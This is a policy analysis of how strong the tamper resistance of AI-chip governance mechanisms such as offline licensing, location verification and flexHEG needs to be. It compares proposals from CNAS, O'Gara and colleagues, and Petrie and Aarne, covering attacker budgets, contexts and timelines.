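# Tamper-resistance targets proposed for AI chip governance mechanisms

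## What a tamper-resistance target is and which mechanisms need one

A tamper-resistance target specifies what attacks a device must withstand, by whom, for how long, at what cost and on how many units. In AI governance the device is usually an AI chip, one of the specialised processors that companies connect by the thousand to train and run large models. Researchers have proposed governing AI partly through hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), which are features of a chip or its server that verify or enforce a rule about the chip's use. A government might use them to check that an exported chip has stayed where its export licence allows, or that a company has trained no model above an agreed size. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

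AI chip governance mechanisms don't work if the chip's holder can cheaply alter them. Writers on the subject agree on this, but they tend to describe the strength they want only in general terms, such as security against "well-resourced" or "state-level" attackers. How much protection such a phrase implies depends partly on the mechanism, because the value of a compromised chip depends on the rule being enforced.

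### Four mechanisms and the gain from breaking them

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four main mechanisms: offline licensing, location verification, limits on cluster size and workload verification. The paper draws on a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers.

Under offline licensing, a chip stops or slows down unless it holds a valid licence, a small signed file. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a deliberately minimal design. Each licence names one chip, carries its own serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup>, or about twelve days at one gigahertz. The chip checks the regulator's signature, refuses any serial number it has already passed, adds the allowance to a meter and counts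 down as it works. At zero it halts until a new licence arrives. An attacker who can falsify the meter, reuse old licences or disable the halt can run a smuggled or stolen chip indefinitely, and the regulator cannot switch it off. A later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), spreads the check over thousands of separate blocks on the chip, so that a physical attack has no single point of failure to target. No protection on the chip can prevent theft of the regulator's signing key, which would be worse than any of these attacks because the thief could write licences for every chip.

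Location verification uses the speed of light to work out how far away a chip could be at most. Servers in known places send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply, and a quicker reply means a shorter maximum distance. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, presents this as a way to detect smuggling without learning a chip's precise position. The scheme depends on keeping the private key inside the chip secret. An owner who can copy that key into a second device can leave that device in a permitted country to answer the challenges while the real chip works somewhere else. The real chip can then stay in use even if the rules disable chips that are out of place. Owners could also try to shorten reply times with faster private lines, or interfere with the servers. Those attacks happen outside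 the chip, so they need their own defences.

Limits on cluster size rely on frontier training needing very many chips that exchange data at high speed. In the "fixed set" version, a chip has fast connections only to the other chips in its own pod. In the "adjustable cap" version, chips check one another's identities and will not connect beyond a number that a regulator can change. Defeating the limit lets someone combine several permitted small clusters into one forbidden large one. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this may take only a few compromised chips, which could pass averaged gradients (the numerical updates that keep the parts of a training run in step) between clusters that otherwise comply. Developers may also be able to avoid the limit without tampering, by training over slower connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have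 already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. If such methods keep up with the frontier, stronger tamper resistance will not make a bandwidth limit effective.

Workload verification has the chip sign statements about what it has done. The simplest statements count operations or hours of activity, others separate AI work from other computing, and the most detailed attest that a particular model came from particular code and data. An attacker who corrupts the measurements or obtains the signing key can train a prohibited model while the records show compliance. An owner who can delete records can hide the training without forging anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore makes secure boot a prerequisite. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could ensure that the chip records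 every workload.

### The owner as attacker

Most commercial chip security protects a device's owner or user from others, such as thieves, malicious programs or other customers on the same cloud server. HEMs may have to resist the owner. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to circumvent a mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation. Unlike a thief, an owner can take the chip to a laboratory, keep it there for months, ruin it and start again on another, and nobody on the premises has a reason to report the tampering.

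Designing AI chips to resist physical attacks by their operators would depart from normal practice. Nvidia's H100 and some other AI chips offer confidential computing, which lets customers run work on a rented machine without exposing it to the machine's operator. The operator has the hardware, but these systems generally don't promise to stop sophisticated physical attacks, as Ansari notes. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) likewise criticizes trusted execution environments, the isolated areas of a processor that confidential computing uses, because their users have to trust that whoever has physical access will not attack.

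Some products do restrict their owners. An iPhone blocks unauthorised software, and Intel sells some chip features under licences that the chip enforces. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, individual researchers on low budgets have repeatedly beaten the hardware security of leading companies, although publicly known ways of unlocking iPhones now work only on phones that have missed several years of updates. The iPhone case is encouraging, but it's weak evidence about AI chips. Unlocking a large cluster could bring a commercial or military advantage, so attackers would spend more on it than on unlocking a phone to get a choice of apps.

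### What "tamper-proof" means

O'Gara and colleagues use "anti-tamper" for any measure that makes physical tampering harder, and define four narrower terms:

- **Tamper-proof** measures make tampering impossible for every relevant attacker, given that attacker's capabilities and budget.
- **Tamper-resistant** measures raise the cost beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all.
- **Tamper-evident** measures do not prevent tampering, but let an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply.
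- **Tamper-responsive** measures react to an intrusion they detect, for example by deleting keys. (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent".)

Whether hardware is "tamper-proof" or only "tamper-resistant" thus depends on attackers' budgets as much as on the hardware. An enclosure that costs $2 million to defeat is tamper-proof if the only relevant attackers are smugglers with $500,000 each, but only tamper-resistant if they also include a company with $10 million. Engineers can't work out what to build from either term until someone specifies who the relevant attackers are and what they can spend.

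The other two terms are also imprecise. Whether a device counts as "tamper-evident" depends on how quick and cheap the inspection has to be. "Tamper-responsive" means that a device reacts when it detects tampering, but it doesn't imply any particular strength, because an intruder the sensors miss triggers no response.

### Five questions

A complete target must specify the attacker, what they are trying to do and on how many chips, their limits on time and money, and how confidently the defender expects the protection to hold.

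Ansari classifies attackers by resources, with tiers for commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation-states, while CNAS classifies them by setting, with minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. Neither classification specifies the attacker's goal. Reading a key out of a chip, running the chip without a licence, and doing either without an inspector noticing could cost an attacker very different amounts. An enclosure that destroys the chip when opened may stop an owner who wants to use that chip, but do much less against one willing to sacrifice a few chips to learn how the design works.

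The literature on these mechanisms has the least detail on the time and money an attack would take. Petrie plausibly expects that physical attacks on firmware-based licensing might need expensive equipment and be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips, but gives no figure for the expense. Petrie is clearer about the number of chips, and gives priority to stopping cheap attacks that scale to thousands. That makes sense for licensing, where each smuggled chip must be broken separately, but is a poor fit for cluster limits, where breaking a handful of bridging chips might be enough. The cost of finding an attack (the first-break cost) can also differ greatly from the cost of repeating it (the per-chip cost), so a single sum is ambiguous unless the target specifies how many chips it covers.

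Confidence is an easily forgotten part of a target. Testing can reveal an attack but can't prove that none exists, so the defender can never be certain that a mechanism is secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives 90% as an illustrative level of credence that a verifier might accept for each part of a verification scheme. That scheme has four main parts, and if each holds with 90% probability, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is about 66%.

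The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a proposed design that puts an AI chip and an auditable processor inside a protective enclosure. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) want it to be "robust to tampering even from state-level adversaries". The table compares a short form of that aim with a complete target. The figures in the right-hand column are invented and only illustrate the form of a target.

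| Question | "Secure against states" | An invented complete target |
|---|---|---|
| Which attacker? | A state, though any state from the poorest to the richest would fit | A state laboratory with its own chip-analysis equipment and 200 chips to experiment on |
| Trying to do what? | Open | Run chips without a valid licence and pass routine inspections |
| Within what time and money? | Open | Three years and $50 million in total |
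| On how many chips? | Open | At least 1,000 from a fleet of 100,000 |
| With what confidence? | Open | Independent evaluators put the chance of success below 10% |

The short phrase partly answers one question and leaves four open, so people who endorse it can still disagree about whether a given chip qualifies. Ansari judges that states with specialised laboratories can realistically edit or probe individual chips, but that doing so to thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. If that's right, the same chip could fail a target that requires stopping states from breaking one chip, but meet a target that requires stopping them from breaking a thousand. Petrie and colleagues offer the phrase as an aim. They say they are uncertain what level of security is achievable, and that this level will determine where the design is suitable for use.

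### Time to break and time to build

Most of the time figures in proposals for HEMs are estimates of how long the protection would take to build. CNAS estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. Ansari repeats that range and adds four years for the chips to become widespread enough. Petrie thinks firmware-based licensing could reach chips within 12 months in the best case, with a sturdier hardware version following in two to four years. Petrie and colleagues expect research and development for FlexHEG to take "several years". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying AI development in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort.

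These figures are how long a protection takes to design, not how long it takes to break. A protection might be broken in a week even if it took four years to design, or never be broken even if it took only one. The two are easy to confuse because a sentence that puts "tamper-proofing" next to "18 months to four years" can read as though the protection lasts that long.

The time an attacker needs should instead be compared with how long the protection has to last. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in service for about three years, or that operators upgrade every two, and argue that this turnover limits the damage from an attack if each new generation fixes the flaws of the last. On that assumption, an attack that takes longer than a generation's service life comes too late to matter much. But an attacker can start work as soon as the first chip goes on sale. If a design stays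 on sale for two years and each chip then works for three, the last chips retire five years after that date, so a three-year target would leave them exposed. Retired chips also still work, and an attacker may be content with them.

Firmware flaws allow a shorter target because an update can fix them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a FlexHEG chip could stop working unless its owner installs an update about every three months. A firmware attack would then have to succeed before the next update, rather than at any time in the chip's life. Hardware flaws usually remain until someone replaces the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre processors Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

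## Targets that vary with how hostile the setting is

Because "state-level" is such a broad phrase, one option is to set a different target for each setting in which a chip might operate. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report published by CNAS in January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argue that the defences a mechanism needs depend on the context in which it is used. In their view, a chip in the data centre of a cooperative domestic company needs much less protection than the same chip in a hostile state.

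### Three contexts

The three contexts differ in how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers "do not spend much" on defeating the mechanism. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend "substantial" resources, but only on tampering that they expect to keep secret. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend "very significant" resources and do not care whether the tampering is discovered. A cloud company that must report its large training runs to its own government might be minimally adversarial. A smuggler who wants to keep buying chips would be covertly adversarial, and a state that has withdrawn from a treaty would be openly adversarial.

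Which protections work depends on the attacker's fear of discovery as well as their budget. Tamper evidence can deter a covert attacker who could easily afford to break the chip, as long as somebody inspects the chip. An overt attacker has no reason to care about a broken seal, so the chip itself has to resist the attack or stop working.

In their CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers list the protections each context requires and estimate how long minimal and ideal versions would take to develop. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting newsletter article, roughly matches the contexts to three kinds of mechanism and gives one development time for each, based on the CNAS estimates.

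| Context | Attackers | Protection | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spend little | Firmware that uses security features already on the chip | Months |
| Covertly adversarial | Spend substantially, fear discovery | Tamper evidence, with occasional physical inspections | 1 to 4 years |
| Openly adversarial | Spend very significantly, do not fear discovery | Tamper-proofing | 4 to 8 years |

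These are again times to build a protection, not to break one.

### Two estimates for the same work

The summary of *Secure, Governable Chips* gives a more optimistic estimate than the table for the hardest case. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimate 18 months to four years there for both tamper evidence and tamper-proofing. This is well within the table's range for tamper evidence, but overlaps with the range for tamper-proofing only at four years.

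The most likely explanation is that the summary counts a minimal version as adequate, while the longer range describes an ideal one. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* seems to treat the four to eight years as an estimate for an ideal version, since it subtracts a year from that range for recent progress, a discount it proposes only for ideal versions. A government planning around the shorter estimate might therefore assume that a chip it could safely let into an openly hostile country will take at most four years, when it may take at least four.

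Both estimates also assume a serious effort by chipmakers. According to the same article, chip companies have not so far led the work on tamper evidence and tamper-proofing. If so, the work is less far along than the time since January 2024 would suggest. The CNAS report does not estimate what the work would cost.

Other estimates partly support the lower-difficulty rows. Petrie roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept of firmware-based licensing and six for a more robust version, which agrees with "months". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to four years for trusted execution environments suitable for verification, and notes that it is unclear how well current ones resist attackers. But it lists the CNAS report among its previous work, so its estimate may not be independent of that report.

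Tamper-proofing takes longest partly because AI chips are hard to enclose. Their heavy cooling and very fast connections to other chips must cross the barrier meant to keep intruders out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes making such protection compatible with leading AI chips, affordably and at scale, as an unsolved challenge.

### The case for grading

The best argument for graded targets is that a single high target would leave chips with no protection for years. Aarne, Fist and Withers propose starting with firmware updates that add an early form of operating licence to exported chips, tied to the terms of the export licence. They suggest this as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. Those chips would be exported anyway, so if a weak mechanism fails, the exporting government is roughly where it would have been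 without one, provided officials haven't relaxed other precautions because of it.

The next stage would make devices tamper-evident, which could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for visits.

Using tamper-evident devices instead of tamper-proof chips could save about three years. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* allows three to seven years to develop tamper-proof mechanisms and another three to five to replace the chips in major data centres. Counting from early 2026, wide deployment becomes feasible in about 2032 at the earliest. For tamper-evident devices fitted to existing servers, it allows one to four years of development and two to four of deployment, so the earliest date is about 2029. Both dates slip by perhaps a year if chipmakers wait for governments to settle the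 policy first. The article calls these dates feasible, which is a weaker claim than calling them likely, but the gap between them doesn't depend much on the starting point.

Early deployment would also show where a mechanism fails before much depends on it. Aarne, Fist and Withers want governments to rely on mechanisms in increasingly difficult settings, while also using red-teaming and bug bounties. Their proposed chip design suits this plan. A hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip would stop the chip from running unless its firmware was valid and up to date, so an owner could not refuse an update that fixes a known flaw. Governments could also mandate the hardware now and leave some functions unused until a policy requires them.

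A lower target can be sensible as more than a stopgap. O'Gara and colleagues write that, for a "friendly actor", the easiest way to check how a cluster is connected may be the management software that data centres already use. They doubt such software could enforce a limit on someone determined to evade it, because tampering might be cheap. But an operator who only wants to demonstrate compliance gains little from a sealed enclosure that makes cooling and repairs harder.

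Export policy could give chip companies a reason to meet higher security grades. Aarne, Fist and Withers propose that the US Commerce Department license chips for different places according to their security features. They also propose "advance export market commitments", in which the department would promise companies better access to foreign markets if they install specified features. It might promise not to extend export controls to new countries, or to relax its usual refusal of licences for some lower-risk customers in China. Companies would then pay for the research themselves, because export controls cost them a great deal of revenue. A graded scheme could reward each improvement with a larger market, whereas a single state-level target would offer no reward until companies met it.

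Staging assumes that each level of protection leads on to the next, which may not hold for physical defences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which Aarne co-wrote, points out that engineers can often check that existing firmware and chip logic are correct, but that physical defences are much harder to verify formally. It concludes that existing tamper protections may prove insufficient for high-stakes international uses, and that the parties may need to design new ones together. The last stage would then be a separate project, and governments that finished the earlier stages before starting it would lose some of the time that staging was meant to save.

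### Placing a country in a context

The scheme's main weakness is that it doesn't attach dollar amounts to "do not spend much", "substantial" and "very significant". One reader might take "substantial" to mean $1 million and another $100 million, and they would ask engineers for very different chips. They could also place the same country in different contexts even if they agreed on what it was likely to do.

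People who agree that targets should vary with the setting can still differ widely over China. Aarne, Fist and Withers use exports of controlled chips to China as their example of a more adversarial environment, where mechanisms would need substantial testing before anyone relied on them. They still consider easier licensing for lower-risk customers there. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also proposes market access in return for security features, but only for allied and neutral countries. It excludes China and Russia because of the risk that buyers there would circumvent the features. The disagreement is partly about foreign policy, which engineering figures cannot settle. But if both sides stated the cost of defeating the proposed protections, they could at least ask whether a particular Chinese customer would be able and willing to pay it.

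A second difficulty is that chips don't always stay in the setting they were licensed for. In their December 2024 CNAS working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri describe a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A tamper-resistance target based on the Malaysian importer would have been too low for whoever ended up with the chips. They estimate that a shell company costs only a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up.

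The relevant setting is wherever the chip might plausibly end up, so the case for low targets is weaker in countries with active smuggling routes. Location checks and expiring licences could make smuggled chips less useful, but the more hostile owner would by then possess those mechanisms too. A low target makes most sense where chips are hard to move unnoticed or where losing some of them would do little to weaken the rule.

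The contexts also assign higher spending to more open attackers, but the two don't always go together. A state that secretly breaks a treaty is covert because it strongly fears discovery, but it has a national budget, so "substantial" may badly understate what it would spend. A small company beyond the reach of American law might have little money and no fear of discovery. Tamper evidence would be useless against it, and full tamper-proofing would be far more than is needed against an attacker with so little money. Rating money and fear of discovery separately would handle both cases better.

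To fill in the missing sums, Aarne, Fist and Withers recommend that the Commerce Department work with the intelligence community and the Department of Homeland Security to determine the required features by analysing specific threat models for different export settings. This is reasonable, because intelligence agencies should know more than a think tank about a given state's laboratories and budgets, and may be unable to publish what they know. Any figure would also need revision as attackers improve.

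Still, the recommendation specifies who should do the analysis but not how. A threat model describes an attacker, but someone must then decide how much resistance is enough. A list of features doesn't answer that question either, since two chips could both have tamper-evident enclosures that differ enormously in how hard they are to open without leaving a mark. The department would still have to decide how strong each feature must be, which the three contexts also left open.

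### Later uses of the idea

In their December 2024 working paper, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri again say that the necessary defences depend on context. They argue that enclosures need not be completely tamper-proof, because they can still deter attackers "if the tampering is expensive enough or risks the destruction of the chip". The risk of destruction adds to the cost even if the tampering itself is cheap. For example, if a chip costs $30,000 and half of all attempts to open the enclosure ruin it, an attacker uses up two chips on average for each one that works, and pays $60,000 before labour and equipment.

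Requiring tampering to be "expensive enough" is more useful than just requiring strong protection, because it suggests comparing the cost of tampering with what a working chip is worth to the attacker. The working paper doesn't give a figure for "expensive enough". It cites an estimate that software-only location verification would take less than $1 million of investment, but that is the cost of building the mechanism, not defeating it.

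Fist, Burga and Chilukuri also make the link to export licences more concrete. For countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, they suggest that the Commerce Department keep its presumption of approval for chips with secure location verification and presume denial for chips without it. Tamper-resistant licensing and limits on cluster size could be added later to reduce the value of smuggled chips. Exporters would then know which feature to install, but not how secure it had to be. To address this, they ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to collect existing hardware-security standards and fill the gaps for different operating environments. That could lead to a method for setting the required level of security, but the working paper does not work one out.

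O'Gara and colleagues consider stronger attackers, writing that robust anti-tamper techniques will be essential against well-resourced actors, "potentially up to and including state-level actors". The word "potentially" allows for lower targets in some settings, and some of their other remarks suggest which. They think that a government might need extremely high confidence in a mechanism before rolling back existing export controls, and would probably still want other layers of defence. They think it more feasible that hardware mechanisms would make governments less likely to extend the controls to more countries.

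Unlike the three contexts, this ties the target to the decision that depends on the chip. The same chip in the same country might be secure enough as one safeguard among several but too weak to replace an export ban. Aarne, Fist and Withers grade mainly by the attacker's effort and fear of discovery, so their scheme doesn't directly account for how much a government stands to lose if the mechanism fails.

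O'Gara and colleagues do not attach a sum of money, a length of time or a number of chips to "state-level", and they treat robust protection as an open research challenge. They also ask whether engineers could build adjustable limits on cluster size that "moderately resourced actors" could not easily bypass, but they give no budget for that tier either. They come closest to giving a scale when they note that each frontier developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more on its efforts. A hypothetical company that spent $500 million and diverted 1% of it to tampering would have $5 million, which suggests that even a target meant for companies, well short of "state-level", may have to allow for attackers with millions of dollars.

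## The target of withstanding states: flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A graded scheme lets governments begin with weak protection where attackers are weak, but the flexHEG proposal begins with the hardest case. Its designers want chips that rival states could rely on to hold each other to an agreement about AI, so the owner trying to defeat the chip may be a government with its own laboratories and intelligence services.

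### A substitute for a trusted inspector

In a flexHEG device, a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions going in and out. It keeps a running count of the computation used to produce each result and passes the signed count to the next device. A developer could use the final total to prove that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. The processor can also block work that breaks a rule.

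If sensors in the enclosure around both chips detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys. It can also permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Without that separation, a hostile state might be able to shut down a rival's chips all at once.

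States could in principle appoint an inspector who saw everything and reported only whether each side was complying. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find anyone whom all the major powers would trust with that much access, so they want the chip to do this instead. Each side must then trust devices that its rival owns. Publishing the design lets everyone look for hidden surveillance or off-switches, but it doesn't stop an owner from altering a device later, which the enclosure is meant to prevent. In *Part III*, the study of international security applications cited earlier, Aarne and Petrie (2025) name the participating states themselves as the main attackers to defend against.

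The best argument for such a high target is that punishment may come too late. *Memo* (August 2024), a short outline of the proposal, warns that penalties after the fact could be pointless if breaking a rule led to an AI catastrophe. A state that gained a decisive advantage from a forbidden model might also be too powerful for anyone to punish. On this view, the chip has to prevent the violation, and it is not enough for an inspector to find a broken seal a month later.

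Privacy is another reason the enclosure would have to be close to perfect. David Dalrymple, who developed the original concept, wanted a chip that would enforce agreed rules without reporting anything to an authority, or even requiring one to know who owned each chip or where it was. Without inspections or a register of owners, there would be no other way to catch an owner who got through the enclosure.

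### How the target changed

*Memo* sets a nearly absolute requirement. There must be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" while keeping the device working, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering. The requirement sets no limit on the attacker's money, time or supply of chips. *Memo* presents the design as a way to do without chip registries and human inspections. It expresses hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. However, it rates the necessary components at only levels 2 to 6 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, and calls for all of them to reach at least level 7.

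Dalrymple (davidad) gave a similar criterion in a talk at the Paris AI Security Forum 2025. An owner can always crush a machine or slice it open, but he said that a *flexHEG* chip attacked this way "should fail bricked", meaning that it can no longer compute and holds no readable data. This should be true even if foreign governments are secretly helping the owner.

This target is easy to apply to a single attack, since it only requires checking whether the chip still works or gives up its data afterwards. But it has to hold for every possible attack. Dalrymple argues that it can, mostly on physical grounds. A device has a limited volume with a surface around it, so engineers should be able to list every way through the surface and guard each one. This suggests the problem is solvable in principle, but engineers can't be sure their list is complete. Dalrymple considers physical security "less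 clearly possible" than software without exploitable bugs.

In the interim report of August 2024, which contains the phrase "state-level adversaries", Petrie and colleagues already described a fallback. Ideally circumvention would be technically infeasible, they wrote, but a somewhat easier goal was to make it "so costly, per-device, that it is not worthwhile". They suggested random inspections for further assurance. They also noted that a high cost per device is not always enough, because some secrets need to be extracted only once for the damage to be done.

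Later that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's funding call *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) made this easier goal the main one. It explains that robustness to states does not require making successful attacks impossible, but probably does require making them expensive enough to be unattractive. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, so it might be enough if attacking each chip required an expensive physical operation that often failed. But the call also asks for "high confidence that no compliance violations will occur", a much stricter requirement.

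ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study, published in April 2025, that also contains both versions of the target. In the summary of the first part, Petrie and colleagues still want enclosures that resist "even highly-motivated nation states". In the appendix on threats in *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) ask only that circumvention not be worthwhile "for most actors in most circumstances", which is a much weaker requirement.

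The shift from making tampering impossible to making it expensive is mostly a clarification. The goal has been cost-based since the interim report, and the work's funders adopted it within months. Those who wrote "state-level" apparently did not mean that no state could ever break a chip.

Other changes do scale back the original vision, and the authors acknowledge most of them openly. In an appendix on that vision, Petrie and colleagues judge key parts of it, including a device "impervious to physical tampering", likely infeasible for early versions. They think it implausible that anyone could justifiably trust the protections to be essentially flawless before the technology had been widely used. Occasional inspections are therefore probably necessary, and inspectors need a register of who owns each chip and where it is. Aarne and Petrie would drop the register only if every device were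 perfectly tamper-proof, the chips could block every violation and nobody was worried about chips without the mechanism. They consider all this very unlikely when states first rely on the system.

So the weaker enclosure provides less of the privacy that made the original idea attractive. Permanent disablement, a standard part of the design in the interim report, is also now optional. The phrase "most actors" could exclude the few states with the most to gain from cheating, which were the reason for the high target.

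### The attackers and their staff

Petrie and Aarne describe the expected attackers in more detail than most writers on these mechanisms. Their appendix gives a rough size for the attacking team in each of three governance settings.

| Use of the device | Attacker | Staff | What restrains the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | An AI developer acting covertly | A small number of trusted employees | Whistleblowers and random inspections |
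| Verifying a treaty | A state acting covertly | Potentially hundreds of specialists | Foreign intelligence, inspections and tamper-evident packaging |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state that may break it openly | Possibly thousands of technical experts | Mainly the difficulty of the attack |

A company that tampers with its chips can't let many people know, because any of them might report it. If inspectors check for tampering, the company must also leave no obvious marks or limit itself to a few chips that it can plausibly report as lost. A state in the treaty-verification setting must also hide its tampering, since a state willing to cheat openly could stop cooperating with verification. The enforcement setting, where the chips themselves are supposed to keep a state to its promise, is the only one in which the design has to withstand a government willing to tamper openly.

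The appendix also covers a fourth use, protecting AI models from theft, but gives no team size for it. The attacker in this case is an outsider or a rogue employee, and compromising one device could be enough to steal a valuable model.

These team sizes have very little evidence behind them. Petrie and Aarne cite only the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which, by their account, dozens of employees helped make cars pass tests they should have failed. That case supports the idea that corporate deception involves limited numbers of people, although dozens is more than a handful. It is also an uncertain guide to how many people a careful company would use, because it was exposed, and conspiracies that stay secret may be smaller or better run.

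Petrie and Aarne justify "hundreds" for covert states by saying that this kind of operation is close to what national security agencies already do. That is sensible, but they don't cite a past programme of similar size, and they give no basis for "thousands". The three sizes are best read as order-of-magnitude guesses.

Even if the guesses about the number of people are right, the appendix gives neither salaries nor durations, so engineers can't tell from it what budget they should design against. If each specialist cost $200,000 a year and the work took two years, a team of 10 would cost $4 million, a team of 300 $120 million and a team of 3,000 $1.2 billion, before equipment and ruined chips. If the work took six years, each sum would triple.

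The sums would also mainly cover the first-break cost, since Petrie and Aarne imagine the thousands of experts searching for flaws. The per-chip cost would depend on how often the attack fails, how long it takes and how much equipment is available, none of which is determined by the number of experts.

### When the attacker helps to design the lock

Under a treaty, states will want a say in the design of a device that governs their own chips, and a state that takes part could introduce a subtle weakness known only to itself. Domestic rules mostly avoid this problem. Petrie and Aarne think such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out. A state that succeeded might not need hundreds of specialists to break the device later, so a target based on the effort needed to break a design without such a weakness would not account for this attack.

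Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build an enclosure and put one inside the other, so that an attacker would have to get through both. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each builder a strong reason to build them well. They accept that duplicating components would cost more, but think that an increase from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip would not make the approach unworkable.

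They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices, and here they do give a probability. If inspectors test one device in 1,000, and a factory has slipped in 1,000 compromised ones, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%.

With only 100 compromised devices, the chance of detection falls to about 10%. The calculation assumes that the testers would recognise a compromised device. It also covers only compromise during manufacture, and an owner could still compromise a sound device later. But it at least relates the size of the attack to the defender's chance of detecting it, which the requirement for the enclosure does not.

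### Figures for cost and timing, none for strength

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a full flexHEG system and quantify several of them. One is that the hardware should not add much to the cost of a data centre. As a rough guess, they put an acceptable increase at 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level support.

They also want the system to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies plan to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and developers may still use the hardware in them for more advanced AI in the following decade. A system that arrived after most of the construction would miss much of the hardware it was meant to govern.

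The requirement for "resistance to invasive attacks" has no such figure, so it specifies what kind of enclosure to build but not how hard it should be to get through. It can be met with either tamper evidence, to discourage covert attackers, or a tamper response that permanently disables the chip, to discourage overt ones. The choice depends on what the device has to guarantee. Tamper evidence is enough for checking what a chip has already done, provided that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. A promise about what a chip will do in future needs the tamper response, because the owner might otherwise break the device and ignore the promise.

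The cost limits are difficult to use because there is no figure for resistance. A designer with $20 million to protect a data centre can work out which sensors and enclosures the money will buy, but not whether they are good enough or whether the project should ask for the 20% budget instead.

The deadline also makes strong protection harder to achieve. Building the mechanism into the chip would give the best security, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, chips with the mechanism would have displaced the others between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding parts to existing servers is faster, perhaps two to four years if integration goes smoothly, but those parts may be easier for an attacker to separate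 from the chip.

Their own plan prioritizes speed. They outline a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million, whose first project is a "best-effort" tamper-evident enclosure that could be in use within one to three years. They allow 2 to 10 person-years for adapting existing methods. An enclosure that could withstand a state acting openly might become a separate project, and they suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether it is feasible.

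They have good reason to be cautious. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues called it "unclear" whether states could compromise the best secure enclosures. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne judged that states probably can, although some of the most highly certified enclosures have no publicly known break. They don't cite a new attack to explain the change. The cost of defeating each additional device is unknown in both documents, and in 2025 they call it difficult to estimate.

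This gap matters because their standard for "secure enough" depends on how hard and expensive it is to compromise each chip. If a state can open an enclosure for $1,000 a chip, the design is probably useless against it. If each chip takes a specialist laboratory a month and half the chips are destroyed, the same enclosure might be good enough for a treaty, even though a state can "likely compromise" it.

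The other half of the comparison, what a state would gain, is just as uncertain. Petrie and colleagues come closest to an estimate with a simple game-theoretic model of whether states would keep to an agreement. It suggests that an agreement could be stable if three conditions hold:

- Others would detect cheating quickly enough that the cheater had at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed.
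- The states believe that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
- They don't see winning as more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power.

A rough calculation shows why these values matter. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, then cheating is worth about 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, almost the same as complying. A state that valued victory more, or expected to stay hidden longer, would have a reason to cheat.

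The model measures the gain in the chance of victory, which a designer can't directly compare with the dollar cost of opening an enclosure. But it suggests that a state expecting to dominate its rivals might spend almost any amount to break its chips. Against such a state, making tampering cost more than it gains may be no easier than making it impossible.

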